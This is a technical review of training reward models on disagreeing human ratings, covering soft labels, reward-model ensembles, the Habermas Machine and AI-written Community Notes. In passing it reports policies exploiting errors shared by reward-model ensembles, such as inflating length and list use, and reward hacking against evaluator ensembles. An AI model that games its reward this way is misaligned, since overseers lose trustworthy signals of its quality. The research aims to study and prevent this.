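*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when raters disagree systematically, their vote shares are a better target than any single label. Recent tests, which come from classification rather than preference learning, have had mixed results. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with unstated premises, the model found 71% of implicit cases with soft labels, up from 61%, although the training objective also changed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared soft labels and individual raters' labels with majority labels for detecting sexism in Arabic, and found no clear change in overall accuracy in any of 16 comparisons.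 In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label, whether the classifier was trained on majority labels, soft labels or individual raters' labels.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in reward models, which still didn't clearly separate contested pairs from agreed ones when trained on every label instead of only the majority label. The models did become less decisive in general. On MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, the average predicted probability for the preferred output on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67. A soft label corrects the target for pairs that people have rated, but the reward model still has to predict which new pairs raters would disagree on. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores were better at this.

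### Is the disagreement noise?

Dropping a 3–2 vote makes sense if the raters could easily have answered differently. The most direct way to check is to ask the same raters again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent where they had first called an answer "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%), though with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers used only the "much better" comparisons to test reward models.

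Suppose each of a rater's answers matches their settled preference 80% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the rater would then give the same answer in two sessions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two raters with identical preferences would agree just as often. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between raters at 60–75%. Rates in that range could arise even if all raters had the same preferences.

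Zhang and colleagues examined samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and judged that length was a cause of disagreement in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and errors in the outputs in 14% and 24%. A case could have several causes. They had already excluded pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, which probably removed much of the noise. But a plausible cause doesn't show that the raters would give the same answers again. Someone can prefer short answers and still apply that preference inconsistently. A study could separate systematic differences from inconsistency by measuring how often raters agree with themselves and with one another on the same pairs. If they agree with themselves more often, they must differ from one another in some systematic way.

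Some of the contested pairs involve values. In one MultiPref example, the prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejects the idea while the other lists methods. If a developer drops such pairs, the reward model will still score similar answers based on patterns in uncontested pairs, which settles the dispute without using any annotator's vote on it.

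Flipping labels makes the same problem more serious. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to flip. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, compared with 69% and 57% when one older reward model made the decisions. This is good evidence that many of the original labels were mistakes. But if a flipped label came from someone with minority values, most checkers would probably side with the majority, and their agreement would make the flip look correct.

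### Keeping the split with several reward models

Pairwise calibration tries to reproduce the raters' split by matching the weighted share of reward models that favour response A to the share of raters who do. Halpern and colleagues measure the error as the squared difference between these shares. If raters favour A by 3–2, a single reward model that ranks A first has an error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Three equally weighted models, two of which rank A first, reduce the error to about 0.004. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed for an average error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, however many raters there are.

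Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they build an approximate one step by step. The first reward model learns the vote shares. Each later model learns the current set's remaining error, and the procedure then recalculates all the weights. They trained up to eight models from Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single fixed ranking could, and the gains levelled off at about six.

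A single reward model with soft labels could also predict a 60–40 split through the size of its score gap, so that benchmark is fairly easy to beat. Using several models has an advantage later, during policy training, when optimizing for one reward can turn a 60–40 split into near certainty. Halpern and colleagues instead propose training a separate policy on each reward model. A system could then show several answers, choose the policy that suits the user, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. They didn't train these policies, but they had the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed substantially.

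The method depends on the quality of the votes. If two raters in five clicked carelessly, a calibrated set of reward models has to reproduce their votes too. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove reward models with extreme disagreement with only a limited loss of calibration, but this wouldn't remove ordinary rater errors. They also caution that on highly sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reflecting the split among raters.

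### Agreement between reward models as a guard

Developers also use several reward models for the opposite purpose, lowering the reward where the models diverge. The usual aim is to prevent over-optimisation. If an output scores well only because of one model's mistake, the others should score it lower. Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a penalty for variance:

reward = mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

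If five models all give an output a score of 2, its combined score is 2 under every rule. If they give it 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is still 2, but the minimum is 0 and the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 1.

In their experiments, a larger reward model supplied the true scores, and they flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n selection, ensembles of five raised the final true score over a single reward model by up to about 75% with the flipped labels and 30% without them. When labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance didn't. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

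All five models learned from the same labels with different random seeds, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about a new output, not differences between groups of people. In the college-admissions example, all five could score information about the Pell Grant lower. With a pairwise-calibrated set, a variance penalty would be harmful because it would lower the reward for anything that only some people value.

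Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used labels from real raters and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Reward models that differed from the start of pretraining made a better ensemble than those that differed only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model preferred the summaries selected by the first ensemble to the original model's output in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for the second ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

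But the policy still learned to exploit errors that every ensemble member shared. With an ensemble trained for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves towards text unlike anything in the preference data, and that all the members extrapolate to such text in the same wrong way.

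Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that nothing calculated from the scores alone can reveal an error that every model shares. If every model gives a long-winded answer 2 points too many, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer really were 2 points better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer.

Adding more models helps only with the errors they don't share. For J models whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

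σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

At ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

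Later tests also cast doubt on the advantage of cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the alternatives, while the mean was usually the best or close to it. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and no rule clearly beat the mean at finding correct answers. However, only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

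## Predicting each person's approval and rewarding the group result

Weighting labels requires existing ratings, so a system that scores new statements has to predict what each person would think of them. In one design, each group member first writes a short opinion. A model uses that opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with a candidate statement. An aggregation rule then combines the predictions into a group score.

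### A reward model that reads opinions

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues developed this design at DeepMind in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They put UK participants into groups of four or five and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote an opinion, then rated machine-written consensus statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

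The system used two copies of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. One copy, the generator, read the question and everyone's opinions and wrote candidate statements. The team fine-tuned it on statements that people had rated as good quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the candidates would still take a variety of stances. The other copy became a reward model that read the question x, one person's opinion oᵢ and a candidate y, and returned a number, r(x, oᵢ, y). The group score was

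S(y) = W(r(x, o₁, y), …, r(x, oₙ, y))

where W is the aggregation rule, which was the mean in the main experiments. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one can give a different score for each person, because the opinion behind much of the disagreement is now one of its inputs.

The team trained the reward model on pairs of statements rated by the same person. Six statements per question gave up to 15 pairs, and the team discarded pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less. After two rounds of data collection they had 10,434 pairs.

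To produce a statement for a new group, the generator wrote 16 candidates and the system showed people the one with the highest predicted mean approval. This is best-of-n selection, and the group score was never used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Bakker and colleagues noted that other researchers had found selection to work at least as well as reinforcement learning, and that selection let them change the aggregation rule without retraining. The score did have a small, indirect effect on the generator's weights, because the researchers used the reward model to choose which statements people would rate in the second round, and the generator's final training data included the ones rated highly for quality.

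### What selection added

Participants preferred the selected statements to those from prompted versions of the same model in more than 70% of comparisons. That figure combines the effects of fine-tuning and selection. To isolate selection, the team also tested the fine-tuned generator with one sample and no ranking. On questions that initially split the group, they counted how often each method produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The unranked generator did so in 31.9% of rounds and the full system in 40.8%. The two prompted models did so in 31.6% and 33.8%, so on this measure all of the improvement came from selection. The 95% confidence intervals for the unranked generator and the full system overlap slightly.

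In another test, participants rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the other members of their group. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics not used in training. The comparison is less demanding than it sounds because people wrote those opinions to express their own views, not to win the group's approval.

A statement could also score well by being sensible and well written, whatever the group thought. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues looked at statements that the system had produced from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone. People whose opinions it had left out agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which could be due to chance. The statements therefore depended on what the group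 had written. However, the omitted opinions were missing from both the generator's prompt and the group score, so the test doesn't show which omission lowered agreement.

The choice of aggregation rule made little measurable difference. Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the mean, the product and the minimum of predicted approval, then calculated the same three measures from people's actual ratings. No rule scored highest on the measure it selected for. The only clear difference was that selecting by the mean produced a higher minimum than selecting by the minimum did. They suggest that the rules mostly select the same statements, because selecting by the mean already raised approval among the strongest dissenters.

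The training method may be another explanation. The reward model learns by comparing pairs of statements rated by the same person, which teaches it the differences within that person's scores but not their overall level. Which statement has the higher minimum can depend on that level. Suppose the model's predicted scores for statements A and B are 3 and 2 for Ann, and 0 and 2 for Ben. B has the higher mean and the higher minimum. Adding 5 to both of Ben's scores would fit the training data equally well. B would still have the higher mean, but A would now have the higher minimum, 3 to 2.

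### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next version compared rankings instead of scores, which avoids this problem. Its developers named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching consensus. They presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), and a team that includes several of them reviewed the results in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

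The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Up to five people write their opinions, and the generator writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32.
2. The reward model predicts each person's approval of every candidate and converts the predictions into a ranking for that person.
3. A simulated election combines the rankings, and the group sees the leading candidates.
4. The participants rank these themselves, and the winner of this real vote goes back to the group.
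5. Everyone writes a critique of the winner. The generator uses the critiques to write revised statements, which go through the same two votes.
6. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time by counting how many people rank one above the other. A candidate that beats all the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories.

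Tessler and colleagues defend rankings because one person's strong approval may not equal another's, and because scores may reward people who exaggerate. But rankings lose information that matters for agreement. In the earlier example, statement A, which six people liked and four disliked, would beat the broadly acceptable statement B by six votes to four. Any statement that more than half the group ranks first will win, however much the others dislike it. An election also always produces a winner, even if everyone dislikes every statement.

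The results favoured majorities less than this suggests. An analysis of the text found that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their share. The candidates were all attempts at common ground, so the majority could rarely vote for its own position unmodified.

The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. The critique round raised approval further, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people spent. Groups were also less divided on the issue afterwards. The findings held in a demographically representative UK sample. When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the predicted rankings and the election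 contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

### Objections and the developers' replies

*Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the experiments in Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Participants never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues accept that this gives up chances to build trust and empathy, but they think it also makes people more willing to say what they believe. They leave open whether a group that has never met would stand by its statement when the time came to act on it.

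Blair and Larson object that a fair vote among 32 candidate statements doesn't help a minority whose view appears in none of them, and that the language model that writes them has a kind of control over the agenda. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system ensured varied candidates, beyond a check for exact duplicates. They recommend measuring how well the candidates cover the group's opinions, but haven't yet found a satisfactory measure, because a good compromise may not resemble any of the opinions behind it.

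Two of the risks that Tessler and colleagues raise would be more serious outside the laboratory. The first is that the system assumes people write sincerely. Someone who worked out how it behaves could submit a more extreme opinion than they hold, so that the reward model would predict that they'd disapprove of anything moderate. The second is that a statement that has to please thousands of people may have very little content. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with ten clusters of tables and finally with the clusters themselves.

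The developers also define common ground more loosely than agreement. They take the term from linguistics, where it covers propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. Such acceptance may be enough for a group to move to the next stage of a negotiation, but it is a weaker basis for training a model on what people value.

### Building a statement for the worst-off participant

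Blair and Larson address the agenda problem by applying the fairness rule while the system writes. They represent each participant with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B prompted with that person's opinion. As the statement grows, a search procedure considers several possible next tokens (words or parts of words). It scores each continuation by the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it, and favours those with the highest scores. Looking only one token ahead would encourage hedging, because the safest next word often adds little meaning. One version therefore looks up to four tokens ahead before choosing each token. The other, beam search, keeps the four most promising partial statements at every step.

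The search depends on the copies reacting to relevant words, and a small test suggests they do. When the researchers told the model that it was morning for the user, the probabilities in a sentence about a meal shifted most at the word "spaghetti" or "pancakes".

Their measure is egalitarian perplexity:

EPPL(y) = maxᵢ exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log πᵢ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here πᵢ is participant i's copy of the model and L is the number of tokens. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text higher probability, so the maximum comes from the participant whose copy gives the text the lowest probability. A value of 2.87 means that this copy gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/2.87, or 35%.

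The first test used three questions from the Habermas Machine dataset, with Llama writing and scoring the statements. In a second test, on five questions, Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements, Gemma and Llama scored them separately, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the average of the worst rank any participant gave. Lower numbers are better throughout.

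| Method | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking several tokens ahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 (first test) or 5 (second) | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 10 | – | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 50 | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

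The original Habermas Machine's statements scored 15.69 in the first test, but Chinchilla generated them, and Llama may just be worse at predicting another model's style.

Beam search clearly beat choosing among four samples when the model that guided the search also did the scoring, but its advantage didn't carry over to a different scorer. In the second test, it came second of six when Gemma did the scoring and fifth when Llama did. Generating 50 statements and keeping the best came first under all three scorers. With so few questions, the exact order is uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect if the search had partly optimized for Gemma's scoring.

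All of these scores come from models, and they measure how predictable a text is, not whether people approve of it. Everyone's copy of the model can assign a high probability to a stock phrase that nobody cares about.

### Models that write on a participant's behalf

A stand-in can also take part in the process. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the critique a particular person would have written, given the question, that person's opinion and the draft statement. Their data covered 2,290 people who had used the Habermas Machine, and they kept separate people and questions for testing.

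They argue that a representative is good if the final statement is worth as much to the person as if that person had taken part, even if the representative doesn't reproduce their words. They therefore replaced real critiques with simulated ones, let the machine revise its draft, and used another model to estimate each person's approval of the result. With fine-tuned representatives, estimated approval fell little or not at all, even when everyone in the group was replaced. With models that hadn't been fine-tuned, it fell significantly.

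This test can make a poor representative look good if the machine gives little weight to critiques. When a second language model compared the revised statements directly, it rated them about equally good whichever representative had replaced a single participant. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the machine's tendency to disregard outlying critiques. In one example from the paper, a participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model raised the same concern, but the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the issue's nuances. A group of representatives like the smaller model would appear to agree because they had left out the participants' objections.

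Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for trying out decision procedures, not for replacing people. They say human endorsement would be the soundest test of a representative, but they haven't yet run that test.

### How well simulated raters predict people

Of the several ways to simulate a rater, fine-tuning a model on ratings from the same task has the strongest evidence. Bakker and colleagues' reward model predicted people's choices better than six simple rules, such as picking the longer statement or the one that shared more words with the person's opinion. The second round of data improved its accuracy by only about 1%. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's reward model, built on Chinchilla, also outperformed a much newer model that had only been prompted.

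Prompted models look weaker. Blair and Larson compared 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion with the probabilities a prompted Llama gave those statements. The correlation rose as they gave the model more of each person's opinion, but even with the full text they call it "still somewhat low". *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models playing real people struggled to beat simple text classifiers at predicting reactions on social media, and studies in which such models consistently missed the dynamics of conflict.

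People's inconsistency limits how accurately their ratings can be predicted. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate each statement twice, and a third failed a fairly lenient consistency test. Their ratings were excluded, so the reward model learned from the more predictable two-thirds. It also learned only from pairs with a clear difference in rating, but choosing among 16 drafts from the same generator probably involves comparing many that people would rate similarly.

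Average accuracy can hide large differences in accuracy between people. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be worse for those who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. If the predictions for one person in five are random, selecting by the mean effectively ignores that person, while selecting by the minimum could let their random score decide the outcome. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

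Simulated people may also agree too readily. In Shao (2026), *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, groups of language models replayed 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each model started with one participant's initial answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao scored them. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, but in the 45 groups where participation was comparable, the models reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. The models' consensus was unrelated to whether the group had the right answer.

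This finding doesn't apply directly to the reward models above, which predict reactions to a fixed text and don't take part in a discussion. But it would matter for any reward based on whether simulated participants end up agreeing, because a policy could be rewarded for a consensus that real people wouldn't have reached.

### Is agreement in the reward yet?

Recent work trains models to help groups while they talk. In the studies below, researchers measure agreement afterwards rather than using it as a reward.

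Liu and colleagues developed an AI facilitator without changing the underlying model's weights. Another model read transcripts, participants' feedback and the outcomes of past discussions, and wrote a playbook of rules such as when to stay silent. A language-model judge compared what the facilitator would do under the new playbook and the previous one, and its preferences provided the learning signal. The judge's verdicts had matched those of human annotators reasonably well (Cohen's kappa 0.70). Whether a group had agreed could influence the rules only indirectly, through the outcomes of past discussions.

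The researchers then tested the facilitator on 154 new groups of three. In a task where groups had to choose a charity unanimously, 83.8% succeeded, compared with 88.2% of earlier groups whose facilitator followed instructions written by experts. That difference could be due to chance. Participants reported less friction with the learned playbook (1.42 versus 1.60 on a five-point scale), but they hadn't been randomly assigned to the two facilitators.

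Facilitation may not increase agreement much. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) measured consensus in groups that were dividing money between charities. The average consensus score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator and by 26.4 points under one of the facilitation strategies. If groups converge about as much without help, a reward for the rise in consensus would mostly credit the facilitator for agreement the group would have reached anyway.

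In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025), the researchers rewarded models for accuracy on the task but not for building consensus. They then evaluated the models with a separate score that gave substantial weight to agreement between the participants. Keeping agreement out of training preserves its value as a test, since the models have no chance to learn to inflate it.

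### What changes when selection becomes training

A developer could use Bakker and colleagues' group score as a reward without changing its formula. The main difference from using the score to select outputs would be how far the generator's outputs can shift.

When predicted approval is used to select among candidate statements, prediction errors mainly reduce the benefit. If group scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 candidates will score about 1.77 standard deviations above the average on predicted approval. If predicted and actual approval are also jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain in actual approval is half that, or 0.88 standard deviations. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 raises it only to 1.03. All the candidates still come from the original generator, so the correlation that held for its earlier statements should hold for these.

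Training removes that safeguard, and the correlation could become much lower or even negative as the generator changes. Beam search changes no weights, but it dropped from second place to fifth under a new scorer, which suggests how this might begin.

Using several simulated raters gives less protection than it appears to. One reward model makes all five predictions for a group, so a single mistake can make the simulated raters unanimous, just as a shared error can make the members of an ensemble agree.

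Selection also allows people to make the final decision. In the Habermas Machine, participants vote on the leading candidates, criticise the winner and can reject the revision, so they can catch a bad prediction before it does harm. Reinforcement learning updates the weights after each batch of predictions without anyone having read the statements.

The usual remedy is to collect new ratings as the generator changes and retrain the reward model on them. Bakker and colleagues did this once, then stopped because of the cost and the small improvement. They spent about £46,000 on 3,211 participants, or roughly £3 for a group of five to rate one statement. At that price, ratings for 100,000 new statements would cost about £300,000. A developer could afford to have people check a small sample during training, particularly the statements with the highest predicted approval, because reward model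 errors are most likely to have inflated those scores.

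## Training on ratings from people who usually disagree

Collecting ratings during training costs much less where people already rate text for another purpose. Community Notes contributors rate notes to decide which ones appear on X, and the company publishes the data. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 78.8 million ratings of 1.28 million notes by October 2024. The data also show which raters usually disagree with one another, information a developer needs to calculate a bridging score.

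### From predicted ratings to a reward

Li and colleagues propose using these ratings to train a model that writes notes, and call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work as follows:

1. The policy writes a note for a post.
2. A reward model predicts how various types of user would rate the note.
3. The bridging formula turns the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, iₙ.
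4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with iₙ as the reward.

In the earlier example, this reward would steer the policy towards statement B, which both groups found acceptable, rather than statement A, which had the higher mean rating but only one group's support.

Li and colleagues specify that the reward model should predict individual ratings, not the final score, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that individual ratings provide many more training examples, since the 2024 figures work out to about 62 ratings per note and each note has only one final score.

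The final score also depends partly on how many people rated the note, so a model trained to predict that score might learn which posts attract attention rather than which notes people find helpful. If the model instead predicts each person's rating, a developer can simulate the same number of raters for every note and include people from both sides. The predictions also show which side objects, and people can check this against real ratings.

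Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, report no experiment, and no published study appears to have trained a model on exactly this reward. They warn that a policy trained only to maximise the predicted score would end up writing bland notes, and suggest also rewarding new styles and lines of research.

### Selecting notes with a simulated jury

Supernotes, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, uses predicted ratings to select notes without training the model that writes them. It combines several existing notes on a post into one. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidates from different subsets of the notes, and filters remove those that are biased, speculative or too long, or that add new links. A simulated jury then scores the rest.

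Each juror represents a real contributor, and the system describes that person by their viewpoint and leniency scores from the bridging model. A neural network takes these two scores, along with numerical representations of the post and the note, and predicts how likely the contributor is to rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". De and colleagues trained the network on 2.1 million ratings. Unlike the Habermas Machine's reward model, it doesn't need anyone to write an opinion first.

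The system draws each juror's rating at random from these probabilities. Always choosing the most likely rating would inflate the score. If a juror has a 60% chance of choosing "helpful" and a 20% chance of choosing each of the other two ratings, the most likely rating is 1, but the average is 0.7. Since the jurors' positions are fixed, the intercept is a weighted sum of their ratings. A developer could therefore use each juror's average rating directly, which would give the same expected score and a steadier training reward.

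In a test on past posts, the jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing. It did so for 76% of posts with two notes but 49% of posts with more than three.

De and colleagues then asked 42 people, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Part of that preference came from combining several notes into one, so to measure what the jury added, another 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. Where both used the same existing notes, the figure was 59.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 68%.

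These results cover only posts whose Supernote was predicted to do well, with a score above 0.4, the usual threshold for publication. On the participants' ratings, Supernotes scored 0.32 on average and the existing notes 0.24. Some of the Supernotes' shortfall from their predicted scores probably comes from choosing the highest of many imperfect predictions. However, each Supernote received only about five ratings, so the penalties would have lowered its score even if the predictions had been accurate.

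### A note's path through the Community Writer

AI systems have written notes on X since 2 September 2025. Developers connect them through a public programming interface, X labels the notes as AI-generated, and only people can rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, in detail. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X and the Community Writer. They say the Community Writer has the same access as any outside developer's system.

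The process starts with posts that X users have flagged by requesting a note or asking Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, whether the post is true. The interface sorts these posts into four overlapping feeds. The smallest has about 430 posts a day with strong demand for a note, and the largest has about 24,000 with weaker demand. In every feed except the smallest, a model first predicts whether a post will get a note that raters find helpful. The model uses the post's text, its author's record and how people have engaged with it.

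Two models then research each remaining post, and each model either drafts up to three notes or declines. One is Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt, and the other is CN Grok, a version of Grok with additional training on Community Notes data. A small classifier called ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model by predicting whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

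The drafts must then pass three filters. One is a Grok model trained on Community Notes data to predict whether raters will find a note helpful, with a stricter threshold where there is less demand for a note. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, to avoid repeating mistakes. The last checks screenshots of the sources against any images or video in the post. The table shows what happened to the posts in the largest feed over four weeks in June 2026.

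| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the post-selection model | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 76,787 |
| With a note submitted for rating | 8,981 |
| With a note shown as helpful | 946 |

Nearly nine in ten posts with a draft never reached human raters. The filters save raters' time, but if a filter wrongly rejects a good note, no one rates it, so the mistake never appears in the data for later training.

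Once the system submits a note, contributors rate it. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be marked helpful and shown publicly, and at least five to be marked not helpful. Another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it is unlikely to succeed. The model counts ratings separately for people on each side and in the middle to detect one-sided support. The Community Writer can also submit a revised note after one hour and again after three hours.

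Human raters decide which notes X displays, but contributors see proposed notes before that decision. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of protests in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) reports that the account behind the note had published 1,143 notes since 1 September.

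### A quota that rewards agreement

X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day. The limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes counted

A note counts as "helpful" here if it reached helpful status, which depends on its bridging score, so the quota rewards writers for notes that people on different sides approve of. Miller and colleagues give a limit of 50 notes a day for a hit rate of 10%, 200 for 15% and 500 for 20% or more. The daily limit also can't exceed five times the writer's recent average.

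Suppose that out of 100 notes, raters find 15 helpful and 5 not helpful, and leave the other 80 undecided. The 5 are subtracted from the 15, so the hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If the writer had deleted those five notes before they reached "not helpful" status, they would still count in the total but would not be subtracted. The hit rate would then be 15%, and the limit would rise to 200 notes a day. Early deletion also saves raters' time.

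Only writers whose helpful notes outnumber their not helpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days can use the largest feed or see ratings as they arrive, grouped by viewpoint. X decides whether to admit new writers by running ClaimOpinion on 50 trial notes, so they face a similar incentive before anyone has rated their work. These rules reward developers for building systems that win approval from different sides, though they don't change a model's weights.

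### What the June 2026 results measure

From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown as helpful, but its notes received only 22% of ratings. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as other notes. It also used about a quarter as many ratings per note shown, partly because the system deletes failing notes early.

The Community Writer also reached posts that other writers had not covered. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers, and 30% had notes only from people. On posts where both the Community Writer and another writer proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. The number of helpful notes per day, including those written by people, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, but there is no comparison group to show what would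 have happened without AI writers.

These results are strong evidence that the system as a whole can win approval from people who usually disagree, but they don't show that training on ratings caused the success. Miller and colleagues say that CN Grok learned from "inputs about what people previously found helpful", but they don't describe the reward, the loss or the amount of data, or say whether they used reinforcement learning. The training might resemble what Li and colleagues proposed, or it might only teach the model to imitate successful notes. The company has published the Community Writer's code, including the training code for the post-selection and deletion models, but the paper mentions no such release for CN Grok.

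The paper also doesn't isolate the effect of CN Grok's training. The obvious comparison is with Grok 4.20, which works on the same posts with the same filters. When both models produced a note that passed the filters, the system submitted CN Grok's note, and on a random 10% of posts it could submit Grok 4.20's as well. Miller and colleagues don't report how the two models' notes performed. Even that comparison would leave out posts where either model's draft failed the filters, though the filtering records could cover those.

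Among notes that were deleted, reached a verdict or had enough ratings, the Community Writer had a higher share of helpful notes than all other AI writers combined (p = 0.037). But it also differed from them in its choice of posts, its filters and its deletions, so its training may explain little or none of the gap. Outside developers would find it hard to measure the effect of training, because X prohibits the use of its interface or content to train foundation or frontier models.

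When such a system runs in public, people keep rating the model's current writing. Unlike the researchers in the consensus-statement experiments, the developers can retrain the reward model as the policy changes without paying for each new round of ratings. But in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. The ratings will increasingly reflect how people respond to a few systems' writing and contain less information about other kinds of notes.

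### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI note writer with no training on ratings. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence, and a prompted GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They ran their own system, though both had co-written the community-feedback proposal with X staff.

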